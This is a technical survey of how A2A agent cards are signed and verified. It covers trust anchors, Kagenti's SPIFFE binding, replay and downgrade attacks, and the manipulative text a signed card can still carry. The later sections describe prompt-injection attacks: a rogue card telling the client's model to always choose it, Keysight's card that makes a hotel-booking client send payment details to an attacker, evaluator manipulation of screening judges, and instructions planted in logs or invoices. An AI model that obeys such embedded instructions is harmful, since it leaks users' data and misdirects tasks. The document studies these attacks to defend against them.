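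A registry also concentrates the risk. An attacker who controls its issuing process can impersonate every agent in it, while an attacker with one supplier's private key can impersonate only that supplier.

In *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), the registry signs the card. The card contains the registry's address, a stable identifier for the agent, an expiry date and the agent's public key. When a client calls the agent, the agent proves that it has the matching private key, which someone who has only copied the card cannot do. The agent can also hide parts of the card, such as its skills, from some clients. The registry signs hashes of these parts, and the agent reveals the parts only to clients allowed to see them.

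A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without a central registry. Anyone can look up the name and get a document with the owner's current public keys. Depending on the type of DID, this document may be on a blockchain or an ordinary website. A DID on a website is only as secure as the website's domain. The owner can change the keys and keep the name, so partners don't have to store a new key each time.

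*AgentDID* (2026) uses DIDs to authenticate agents. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. The agent signs a reply that contains the nonce and its credentials, and the verifier looks up the agent's public key to check the reply. A recording of an earlier reply fails because it contains the wrong nonce. The paper proves that an attacker who controls the network and any number of other agents has only a negligible chance of passing as the agent, because the attacker would have to forge a signature.

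The signature proves control of the DID, but the manufacturer still has to learn which DID belongs to Example Supplies. It can take the DID from the contract, which amounts to pinning a name instead of a key. Or it can rely on a credential in which an issuer confirms the company's name, which makes that issuer the trust anchor.

The following table compares the options. The third column excludes theft of the supplier's private key, because a thief who has the key doesn't need to attack any of these anchors.

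| Trust anchor | Who vouches for the key | What an attacker must control | How the supplier replaces a key | How clients learn that a key is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key file on the domain | Whoever controls the domain | The domain or the server with the file | Edits the file | They download the file again |
| Pinned key | The staff who accepted it | The handover or the client's key store | Contacts every partner | The supplier tells each of them |
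| Certificate chain | A certificate authority | The authority or the evidence it relies on | Gets a new certificate | Through a CRL or OCSP, or the certificate expires |
| Registry | The registry's operator | The registry or the evidence it relies on | Renews the registration | From the registry, a CRL or OCSP |
| DID | The DID's owner, plus an issuer for the company's name | The DID document or the issuer | Updates the document | They look up the document again |

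Trujillo's text and *SD Agent* are both Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires within six months unless its authors renew it. Both are individual submissions, not agreed standards. *SD Agent* is also based on an older version of A2A. Its sample card uses protocol version 0.2.9, and its claim that A2A cannot verify an agent's identity cryptographically predates the signing procedure in version 1.0.

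An A2A card identifies only the agent that receives tasks. The supplier also wants to know whether a request comes from the manufacturer, and A2A leaves that check to the login. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card for programs that sign the web requests they send. According to the June version of the draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (IETF, 2026), such programs now identify themselves inconsistently, some by a name in the request and others by published lists of their network addresses.

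### How Kagenti ties a card to a program

Inside a company, the question is often which program may use a card. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, groups the pods into namespaces and gives each pod a service account, which determines its permissions. Any program in the cluster could publish a card in which it claims to be the payment processor.

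Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes how Kagenti, a tool for managing agents on Kubernetes, deals with this. It builds on SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address. For the supplier's invoice agent, it might be:

```
spiffe://invoices.example/ns/billing/sa/invoice-agent
```

After the company's trust domain come the namespace, `billing`, and the service account, `invoice-agent`. Kagenti connects the card to this identity in several steps:

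1. The company specifies which namespace and service account may serve the card.
2. When the pod starts, a helper program runs before the agent and gets a certificate from SPIRE that contains the pod's SPIFFE identity.
3. The helper signs the card with the matching private key and puts the certificate chain into the `x5c` field.
4. Kagenti checks the signature, and then the chain against SPIRE's root certificates.
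5. It reads the SPIFFE identity from the signing certificate and compares it with the one the company specified.

Suppose an intruder controls a test program in the same cluster and publishes a copy of the invoice agent's card with a different address. The test program can get a genuine certificate from SPIRE and make a valid signature. But its certificate contains `/ns/test/sa/demo-agent`, so the comparison in the last step fails.

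In audit mode, Kagenti then logs a warning but still treats the card as trusted when agents look for each other, so the intruder's copy works. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut the program off from most network traffic. Red Hat offers audit mode so companies can introduce the check gradually.

The identity refers to a namespace and a service account rather than a particular piece of software. If two programs share an account, either can serve the card, and so can anyone with permission to start pods under that account. The check also passes if an attacker altered the card before deployment, because the program that signs it is genuine. To close this gap, Red Hat is exploring additional signatures made when the software is built.

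Kagenti's signatures are less useful outside the company. The manufacturer would have to obtain SPIRE's root certificates from the supplier and decide to trust them. Its client would also have to read `x5c`, which A2A's signing rules do not mention. The canonical form may also differ, because Red Hat describes removing empty fields from the card before signing, without A2A's exception for required fields.

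Key rotation is also unresolved. SPIRE certificates are usually short-lived, but the helper signs the card only when the pod starts, so the certificate may expire while the agent is running. Red Hat asks readers for feedback on key distribution and rotation, and presents the design as work in progress rather than a supported product.

### Which impersonations the check stops

The next table assumes that the manufacturer has chosen a trust anchor and that its client checks every card against it.

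| What the attacker does | Does the check stop it? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the address in a genuine card | Yes | The client rejects cards with broken signatures |
| Copies the card, changes the address and signs with another key | Yes | The client accepts only keys that the trust anchor connects to this supplier |
| Changes the card and deletes the signature | Yes | The client rejects unsigned cards |
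| Replaces the card in a catalog | Yes | The client doesn't rely on the catalog for the key |
| Registers a false agent with a registry that vouches for keys | No | The registry's staff or software must notice |
| Publishes a signed card on a lookalike domain | No | The client must already know the right domain |
| Distributes an old card that the supplier signed | No | The client needs an expiry date or a newer card for comparison |
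| Takes over the supplier's domain | Sometimes | The trust anchor must not depend on the domain |

An exact copy of a card is of little use to a thief, because it contains the supplier's real address and the client will send its tasks there. The thief has to change the address, which invalidates the signature. Ghumare calls this attack shadowing, a term from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The card mimics a trusted one and differs only in the address. The thief can re-sign the altered card, but only with a different key.

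The check can still fail if the client keeps all accepted keys in one list and accepts any of them for any card. If the manufacturer also trusts a cleaning company's key, the cleaning company, or someone who has stolen its key, can then sign a card in the name of Example Supplies. The client has to record which key belongs to which partner. In AG2, the lookup function receives only `kid` and `jku`, which come from the card's signature. The developer can keep the partners' keys separate by giving each partner's configuration its own verifier.

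### Lookalike domains

A fraudster who registers lnvoices.example can publish a card, put a key file next to it, sign the card and obtain a TLS certificate, just as the supplier does. The signature is valid and correctly shows that the card comes from lnvoices.example. The signature check can't detect that the manufacturer meant to contact a different domain.

Whether a signature prevents impersonation depends on where the client got the domain. In the running example, the manufacturer's staff entered invoices.example when they signed the contract, so the purchasing agent never looks at the fraudster's card. If the agent took the domain from the invoice instead, a forged invoice could direct it to the fraudster's agent, which would confirm the amount and the bank account. Searching for "Example Supplies" in an open marketplace carries the same risk.

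A provider has to serve its card from its own host, which ties the card to that domain. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, calls a published card "impossible to fake" for this reason, but a fraudster can also serve a card from their own host. To detect the fraud, the client needs a trust anchor that vouches for the organization, such as a registry that checks company documents or a person who knows the supplier.

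### Poisoned catalogs and registries

If an intruder changes a card in a catalog, the signature no longer matches, and a client that gets the key from outside the catalog will reject the card. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that ACP, another protocol for communication between agents, lacks this protection when the agent descriptions in its registries have no digital signatures.

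Some catalogs might supply the key together with the card. An intruder can then replace both, and the client is in the same position as with a hijacked domain. A registry that signs cards with its own key is better protected if it keeps that key on a separate system, because an intruder who can only edit the database cannot sign false entries.

A fraudster may also register openly under a false name. If the registration authority accepts the documents, the fraudster gets a genuine certificate, and every later check relies on that mistake. The registry can revoke the certificate once someone notices, which may be after the first fraudulent payment.

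A signature also can't show that an entry is missing. An intruder can delete the supplier's card from a catalog and leave a competitor's in place without forging anything. A client that searches the catalog by skill will then find the competitor's correctly signed card.

### Old cards

Suppose the supplier once ran its invoice agent at a rented address, `https://supplies.oldhost.example/a2a`, then moved to its own servers and gave up the address, which a thief has since rented. The supplier's old card is genuine and contains an address the thief now controls, so the thief doesn't need to forge anything. If the thief can get this card to the purchasing agent, perhaps through a catalog, the signature check will pass. So will the TLS check, because the thief can get a certificate for the old address.

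This is a replay attack, in which the attacker reuses something that was valid earlier. An expiry date limits it. Cards in *SD Agent* have one, but the sample card is valid for a year, which would give the thief plenty of time. With a shorter period, the publisher has to sign new cards more often.

A version number can help clients that have seen a newer card. Trujillo requires each new policy (a document that states what an agent may do) to have a higher version number than the one in force. The `version` field on an A2A card is less reliable because it gives the version of the agent's software, and the specification does not require the supplier to raise it when only an address changes.

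The supplier can make its old cards useless by withdrawing the key that signed them, but it then has to sign all its current cards with a new key and get that key to its partners. A safer habit is to keep control of old addresses for as long as clients might accept the cards that list them.

Clients can also end up with an old card without an attack. To save traffic, a client may ask the server whether a stored card has changed. The specification lets the server answer by comparing a label derived from the card's version number. If the supplier changes an address but forgets to raise the version number, the label stays the same and the client keeps using the old card. The specification also allows a label made from a hash of the card's content, which avoids this problem.

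Attackers can replay other messages besides cards. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes attackers who resubmit old authorization messages or trust confirmations between agents. These messages need their own protection, such as a nonce.

### Why optional signatures weaken the check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that signing is optional in A2A, so an unsigned card can meet the formal requirements and still fail the recipient's own policy. This only happens if the recipient has a policy that requires signatures.

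Checking signatures where they exist but accepting unsigned cards gives almost no protection against a forger. The thief can change the address and delete the `signatures` field, and the purchasing agent will accept the card. This requires no key or cryptographic skill. It works even if the real supplier signs every card, because the client cannot detect that this one should have had a signature.

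Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, in which the attacker gets the two sides to use weaker protection than both support. AG2 prevents this by refusing all unsigned cards. JACS offers a choice of policies. Under "open", it also allows ordinary A2A agents whose cards lack the JACS extension. Under "verified", it rejects those agents, and under "strict", it requires the signer to be in the local trust store.

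If the client requires signatures from everyone, it loses every partner that doesn't sign. The manufacturer can limit this loss by setting the requirement separately for each partner. Once the contract says that Example Supplies signs its cards, or the client has seen one valid signature from it, the client rejects any unsigned card in that supplier's name. Partners that have not started signing can continue as before, with only TLS to protect their cards.

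Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the guide to a website-testing tool, rates a malformed signature as a serious fault and suggests either signing the card correctly or removing the signature field. Either fix makes the card formally valid, but clients that require signatures will still reject a card without one.

### How many public cards carry signatures

It is unclear how many public cards carry signatures. The available surveys give some idea of how carefully publishers follow the A2A format, which matters because a client can only check a signature on a card it can read.

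In July 2026, Lane looked for cards on 22,341 web hosts from APIs.io, a catalog of companies that offer programming interfaces. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers had a card. Lane tested the cards' structure but did not count signatures. Only 10 cards passed every test, and 41 had a serious error, such as a list where the specification calls for an object.

However, Lane's tests may have marked down some cards for following the current format. He counts the field name `supportedInterfaces` as an error and expects `additionalInterfaces`, but version 1.0 of the specification requires `supportedInterfaces`.

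Fifteen of the 65 providers still used the old filename, `agent.json`. Version 0.3 of A2A introduced both the new filename and the signature field, so many of these cards probably predate signatures. The filename alone does not prove that a card is that old, since Bernstein serves a signed card under the old name.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports that by September 2026 the same catalog listed 421 providers with cards, and that 258 of the cards passed its tests. The catalog may have included more companies than in July, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more companies had adopted A2A.

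The manufacturer can make signing a condition of its contracts and exchange keys with each supplier directly, even before signatures become common. An agent that looks for new partners on the open web has no such contract. If it requires signatures, it loses access to every agent that doesn't sign, but if it accepts unsigned cards, a forger can leave the signature out.

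## Genuine cards with false or manipulative content

Suppose the supplier's invoice agent gets one bank account in ten wrong, but the supplier states in the card that the agent always answers correctly. The supplier signs the card with its own key. The purchasing agent correctly accepts the signature even though the statement is false, because the supplier did write the card and nobody has altered it since.

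A signature lets a client check who published an agent card and whether it has been altered, but not whether its content is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat the trustworthiness of a card's text as a separate problem. A publisher can correctly sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills or contains instructions for the client's model.

A card can exaggerate an agent's abilities without anyone intending to deceive. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that language models' assessments of their own competence are poor, so an agent's confident description of itself can be wrong. A claim can also become false later, when the provider replaces the model behind the agent without updating the card. An A2A card either lists a skill or omits it, with no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when the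 claim expires.

The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they pay an average price for all of them, the owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality falls. Mittal expects the same among agents, since a provider that pays for careful testing publishes the same card as one that doesn't. The argument is theoretical, with no new measurements, and applies mainly to open marketplaces. The manufacturer in the running example has no choice of invoice agents, because only Example Supplies can confirm its own invoices.

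### How the text reaches the model

*Agent In the Middle*, an article by the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, shows how a simple client asks its model to choose an agent. The client combines the developer's instructions, the names and descriptions of all available agents, and the user's request into one prompt. A card's publisher can therefore use the card to attempt a prompt injection before the client sends any task.

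The A2A Project, which develops the protocol, warns developers in *a2a samples*, a collection of example programs, to treat everything from an outside agent, including its card, as untrusted input. But according to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the specification doesn't explain how to judge a card beyond its format. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists the same weakness for MCP, where the risky text describes tools instead of agents.

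### Wording alone can decide the choice

A publisher can influence the model without giving it any instructions. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 flight-booking requests. They copied the card of a ticketing agent, changed the wording of one field and recorded which card the models picked:

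- When one name was three times as long but meant the same, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time.
- When one card repeated the same description three times, they chose it in 89.6% of cases, although the repetition added no information.
- When one description was positive and the other negative, they chose the positive one about 98% of the time.
- When the two descriptions were closer in tone, they still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

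The third result is the least surprising, since a negative description is a reason to choose something else. The second is more worrying, because a publisher can repeat a description without saying anything false. The trials cover only one kind of task and two older models, so the percentages may not hold for other clients.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) found a similar effect in skill files, which are packages of instructions that developers add to an agent. The study gave agents pairs of skills that worked identically, but one description in each pair had an extra sentence. The agents picked the altered skill 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice.

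A signature check won't reject a card for a flattering description, and it's hard to say when advertising becomes manipulation. A company that deletes every boast from its cards may lose work to competitors that don't.

### One card that attracts other agents' work

LevelBlue tested a more direct method. Its tester set up a client and four dummy remote agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue. In the rogue's description, the tester claimed it was good at everything and added an instruction to always choose it.

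The tester then asked what one British pound was worth in US dollars. In its printed reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the direct match but wavered, then chose the rogue agent because of the instruction and the broad claim of ability.

The attack is meant for an intruder who already controls one agent in a company. That agent normally receives only its own kind of task. The intruder can rewrite the agent's card to attract other tasks too, then read the data in them and return false results, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate.

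The article's title says the rogue agent will "win" all tasks, but the article reports only one run, on one question. It doesn't name the model, and the tester had written the dummy agents' replies in advance. The demonstration shows that a card can divert a task in this way, but not how often this would work.

The test cards had no signatures. A signature would help against this intruder if the company kept the signing key away from the agent's server, because the intruder couldn't rewrite the description without invalidating the signature. It would not help against a publisher who writes such a description and signs it with a key the client accepts.

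### A card that leaks data from the client

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes an attack in which the client itself gives the data away. Keysight sells network-testing products. Its researchers built a client that books hotels through remote agents, and the attack ran as follows:

1. The client downloaded and stored the cards of its remote agents before any user had made a request. One description contained instructions from the attacker.
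2. A user asked for a hotel room and entered a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The client built a prompt from the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools. One of the tools could send data to any web address.
4. The model followed the instructions in the card. It planned to send the complete booking to the attacker's address first, and then to delegate the task to the hotel agent as usual.
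5. The client's software carried out both actions, since both used permitted tools.

The booking goes ahead, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. By the time the remote agent receives the task, the attacker has the payment details.

This attack can also work against a client that never chooses between agents. If the purchasing agent loads the cards of all the manufacturer's suppliers into every prompt, one supplier's card could affect how the agent handles another supplier's invoices. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by loading only the card it needs and by not giving the model any tool that can send data.

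Keysight reports no success rate or number of runs and doesn't name the model. It published the account alongside simulated versions of the attack for its test product CyPerf, so it had a commercial reason to show that the attack works.

### Copied and cloaked cards in A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, provides larger numbers. The researchers built their test system from the A2A project's official sample code, with one client agent and three remote agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance.

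The researchers tested six kinds of attack. For five, they prepared 100 test cases in each of the three fields. They measured the sixth, capability cloaking, by its effect on ordinary tasks. They also repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, between the user and the system.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | Success rate with the filter |
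|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near-identical copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent that does things its card leaves out | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that wait for input and never supplies it | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Makes two agents revise each other's results endlessly | 100% | 66–73% |
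| Agent-side request forgery | Gets a remote agent to open an internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Puts a script for the user's browser into a result | 100% | 91–94% |

The last four attacks happen after the client has accepted an agent. Some success criteria are generous. For example, script injection counted as successful when a result containing a planted marker reached the client, whether or not a browser ran a script.

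In the card spoofing test, a model had to pick the genuine card from a set that also contained about ten altered copies. Some copies had a letter replaced with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Others had an extra domain in the address or a higher version number. The attack succeeded if the model picked a copy. The 82–83% rate is an average over several models, of which Grok 4 did best.

The rate sounds alarming, but a client that picked at random would choose a copy about 90% of the time, because most of the cards are copies. A smaller test with fewer copies gives a similar picture:

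| Altered copies | Rate at which the model picked a copy | Rate for random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Most of the rise in the attack's success rate follows from arithmetic, since more copies leave less chance of picking the genuine card. Li and colleagues, however, take it as a sign that a few more copies make the attack almost certain to succeed. An appendix also gives a rate of 99% for ten copies, well above the average in the main results.

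The models in the study had almost no way to recognize the genuine card. With one of the two prompts, they only had to find an agent that could do the task, and the copies listed the same skills. The other prompt added security checks, including a valid signature, but the template for the test cards had no signature field. A client could have used ordinary code and the publisher's key to check signatures and reject every copy before the model saw it, because each alteration changes a signed field.

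In capability cloaking, the attacker publishes a card under its own name, so it doesn't need to forge anything. The card lists harmless skills, but the agent behind it has others. Li and colleagues placed one such agent in an otherwise honest system and gave the system ordinary tasks. The score for completed tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

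The cloaked agent had crude instructions to multiply all figures by a factor between 100 and 1,000 and label its output as fabricated. Even so, the researchers recorded a 100% success rate, meaning by their criterion that the system never detected the cloaked agent. A real attacker would choose less conspicuous errors. No check of the card alone, including its signature, can reveal the mismatch, because the skills missing from the card appear only in the agent's behavior.

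### What publishers put in their cards

These tests show what an attacker could write in a card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues studied what publishers actually write by examining the 310 cards they found in a scan of 36.1 million domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Two annotators independently labeled every card, using only its content. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, or 96.8%. Because most cards were benign, annotators who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

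One of the cards advertises a cryptocurrency agent named Einstein. Its description praises the agent's accuracy and states that Einstein should be the top recommendation for certain kinds of tools. A person would probably read this as marketing, but a model choosing an agent may treat it as an instruction.

About 9% of the public cards raised doubts, but only one looked clearly malicious. The annotators didn't test any agents, so a card labeled benign may still belong to a dishonest agent. Cards that companies share privately could have more problems or fewer.

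### Ten kinds of manipulation

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues derived ten types of attack from the public cards and earlier research on prompt injection. Some steer the choice of agent, some misrepresent what the agent can do, and the rest hide the manipulation from automatic checks. Malicious publishers can use all ten in cards they sign themselves.

The researchers then had nine language models judge 260 artificial cards, each containing one of these attacks. The last column below gives the lowest and highest recall (the share of attacks a model caught) among the nine models.

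| Attack | What the publisher does | Recall of the nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Gives the client's model explicit instructions | 43–100% |
| Ranking manipulation | Makes unsupported claims of quality or superiority | 17–86% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the security check and asks for a good verdict | 23–89% |
| Skill deception | Lists false or misleading skills | 23–89% |
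| Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone and dangerous together | 17–100% |
| Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's purpose | 28–100% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or invisible characters | 40–100% |
| Context pollution | Buries an instruction in a mass of harmless text | 20–93% |
| URL pivot | Directs the client to a deceptive address | 33–100% |
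| Metadata gaps | Leaves out or contradicts information to confuse the check | 13–93% |

The judges had particular trouble with ranking manipulation, and even the best one missed 14% of those cards. They detected explicit instructions more easily. An attacker who expects screening therefore has a reason to write persuasive advertising instead of commands, and Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that advertising can work just as well.

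### How SECCARD screens a card

The judges belong to SECCARD, a three-part system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues designed to check a card before the client's main model reads it.

The first is a format check that discards files without the eight required fields. The second converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters, then applies fixed rules to all the text in the card. It looks for commands, superlatives, suspicious addresses, invisible characters, unusually long descriptions and skills that have little in common with the agent's stated purpose. Each finding adds points. A card with fewer than 3 points counts as benign, one with 3 to 7 as suspicious and one with 8 or more as malicious.

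The third part is the judge, a separate language model that reads the card and gives one of the same three verdicts. It has no tools and no memory of earlier cards, so an attacker who manipulates it can't make it send data or start a task. The attacker can still make it give a false verdict of "benign", which lets the card through.

The rules rated the Einstein card "suspicious" because of its superlatives and unsupported precision, while the judges recognized the attempt to influence the choice and rated the card malicious. The advantage of the rules is that they always give the same verdict for the same card and can't be persuaded to change it.

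The judge reads only the name, description, provider, skills and certain addresses, and the software cuts this text off at 6 kilobytes. More than 95% of the public cards fit within this limit. If the client then gives its main model the entire card, an attacker can place instructions after the cutoff, or in the free-text descriptions inside `capabilities` and `securitySchemes`. A client can avoid this by passing on only the text the judge has read.

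### How many alarms are right

The researchers measured only the judges, not the fixed rules or the three parts together. They used the 310 public cards, 600 altered versions of 60 benign public cards, and the 260 artificial cards, which another language model had written.

On the public cards, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 89.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.0%. The suspicious and malicious cards together come to 28, so it correctly flagged 25 and missed 3. Of the 282 benign cards, it wrongly flagged 14. That makes 39 alarms, of which 25 were right:

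```
25 / (25 + 14) = 64%
```

This figure is the precision, the share of alarms that are correct. It's much lower than the recall because benign cards outnumbered doubtful ones ten to one, so even a small error rate on the benign cards produced many false alarms.

Precision falls further if doubtful cards are rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 cards were doubtful, the judge, with the same error rates, would correctly flag about 89 and wrongly flag about 495, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

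The other judges made very different trade-offs on the same cards:

| Judge | Recall, public cards | False positives, public cards | Precision, public cards | Recall, altered cards | Recall, artificial cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 25.9% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 17.8% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
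| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 17.6% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 doubtful public cards but also flagged 129 benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only 2 benign cards but missed 5 doubtful ones. A company with staff to review flagged cards might prefer a model closer to Haiku, but an unsupervised agent using Haiku would lose almost half its honest partners.

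On the artificial cards, recall ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Mistral Nemo's 96.4% on the public cards is not directly comparable, because the researchers counted a malicious public card as caught if the judge labeled it either "suspicious" or "malicious". On the other two sets, only "malicious" counted. A client that blocks cards with either label would therefore catch more of these attacks than the last two columns suggest.

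The results on public cards are also less certain than their decimal places suggest, because there were only 28 doubtful cards and each one changes recall by 3.6 percentage points. Only one of the 28 was malicious, so the figures mainly measure how well the judges agree with two people about borderline cards.

### What screening adds to a signature

Screening assesses what a card's text might do to the client's model, which a signature check does not. It also works on cards from publishers the client has never dealt with. If the client verifies the signature first, it can discard forged cards before any model reads them. It can then store the judge's verdict with the hash of the canonical card and screen the card again only when the publisher changes it. This would save time, since the judges took between 1.1 and 16.9 seconds per card on average.

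A signature also makes it easier to hold a publisher responsible. If the manufacturer finds instructions to its model in a supplier's card, the signed card is good evidence that they came from the supplier, unless someone has stolen the supplier's key.

It's less clear how much screening protects against a determined attacker, who can privately test a card on several judges and reword it until they all approve. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such attackers to future research. They also state that they measured only whether judges detect manipulative text, not whether the text would have succeeded against a working client. Some of the attacks might therefore have had no effect, whether the judges caught or missed them.

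The researchers also didn't test how agents behave once they receive a task. A provider can publish an ordinary card and then return false results, as the cloaked agent in A2ASecBench did. An agent with an accurate card can also return false results if an attacker later compromises it.

### Evidence for the claims in a card

The client needs evidence from outside the card to find out whether a claim is true. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a signed credential backs each skill an agent advertises, and clients check these credentials when they search for agents. The client then has to trust the credential's issuer, so the credential's value depends on how the issuer tested the skill.

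Mittal wants providers to publish measurable claims. For each skill it lists, a provider would also state how often the agent succeeds at it, which test produced the figure, which version of the agent was tested and when the claim expires. An independent evaluator could run the test and sign the result, preferably with enough detail for others to repeat the test.

The client can also test the agent itself with a task whose answer the client already knows. The manufacturer might send the invoice agent an invoice with a deliberately wrong bank account and see whether the agent notices. This reveals poor work, but an agent that behaves well in tests can still cheat later. Mittal therefore adds a record of past results, so that a provider caught making false claims loses future business. In theory, exaggeration becomes unprofitable once keeping it up through tests and repeated dealings costs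 the provider more than it gains.

Such a record requires stable identities, because a provider with a bad reputation could otherwise start again under a new name. Signed cards help by letting the client link past results to the same publisher. But if the supplier replaces the model behind its invoice agent, the old results may no longer apply. The client can account for this only if the supplier discloses the change or the answers visibly get worse.

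## Why a valid signature does not rule out compromise

Suppose an intruder gets into the supplier's systems and adds one line to the invoice agent's instructions, telling it to confirm any invoice that names a certain bank account. The supplier still runs the agent at the same address with the same skills, so the agent card hasn't changed and its signature is still valid. The purchasing agent therefore keeps sending invoices to an agent that now also follows the intruder's instruction.

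A compromised agent is run by the party it claims to belong to, but an attacker influences its behavior. Only some ways of compromising an agent affect its card.

### What the attacker controls

*Delegation Without Trust*, a 2026 analysis of systems in which agents pass work to each other, lists four threats. In one, an attacker steals a login credential and uses it from somewhere else. In the other three, the genuine agent does the damage. Injected text may get the agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, or to use permissions its task doesn't need. Or an attacker may take over a subordinate agent that has more authority than its job requires.

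The table below sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. It assumes that the attacker controls only the item in the first column.

| What the attacker controls | Does the card change? | Is the signature valid? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the signing key | The genuine card doesn't, but the attacker can sign a false one | Yes, on both cards | Anyone who finds the false card and compares it with the genuine one |
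| The supplier's domain | Yes, if the attacker replaces it | On a replaced card, only if clients take the key from that domain | The supplier, when tasks stop arriving, and clients with a pinned key |
| The agent's server | Only if the attacker wants it to | Yes, unless the attacker changes the card and the server cannot sign | The supplier's security staff |
| The build pipeline | Only if the attacker wants it to | Yes, if signing comes after the change | Staff who compare the finished program with its source code |
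| The model or its instructions | No | Yes | The supplier, by comparing the running version with the approved one |
| Tools, or the data behind them | No | Yes | The operator of the tool or database |
| The agent's memory | No | Yes | The supplier, if someone reviews what the agent has stored |
| Only the text the agent reads | No | Yes | The supplier, from records of what the agent read and did |

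A build pipeline is the automated process that turns source code into a finished program and installs it. An intruder in the pipeline can change the agent, the card or both before anyone signs anything.

An attack on a tool can leave the agent itself intact. If the invoice agent looks up account numbers in a database and a thief changes the record there, the agent follows its instructions correctly and still confirms the thief's account. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks, and a false note in it about a new bank account can affect answers weeks after the attacker has gone.

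In the last row, the attacker needs no access to the supplier. A thief could send the manufacturer a forged invoice with an instruction hidden in the reference field. If the purchasing agent passes that field on, the invoice agent reads the instruction and may follow it.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, shows why such an attack is hard to notice. In its example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one project. Text planted in the job's log leads the agent to read files from a second project. The user has access to both projects, so the operating system may record only permitted activity. Reading those files was outside the agent's task, but ordinary access controls usually have no record of the task.

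The manufacturer has even less information to judge by. A false confirmation looks just like a true one, and the manufacturer may discover the fraud only when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

### Stolen signing keys

A thief who copies the supplier's private key can impersonate its invoice agent by signing a card with a different address. The signature check, which normally stops impersonation, accepts the false card because it was signed with the supplier's key. The real agent has not been compromised and continues to work as before. *SoulAuth* (2026), which proposes an identity system for people and AI agents, warns that a failure of this kind need not interrupt anything, because software can keep verifying valid signatures after it has attributed a key to the wrong owner.

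The thief still has to get the false card to the purchasing agent. If the agent always downloads the card from invoices.example and validates the server's TLS certificate, the thief cannot do this with the stolen key alone. If the agent gets the card from a catalog, the thief only needs to change the entry there. A stolen key is therefore most damaging when cards pass through third-party systems.

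Some signing keys were never secret, because Internet standards often print example key pairs that include the private key. If a developer copies one of these examples and forgets to replace the key, the agent's card will verify correctly, but anyone can use the published private key to sign a forged card. Lumar checks whether a card's declared signing key matches one of these published test keys.

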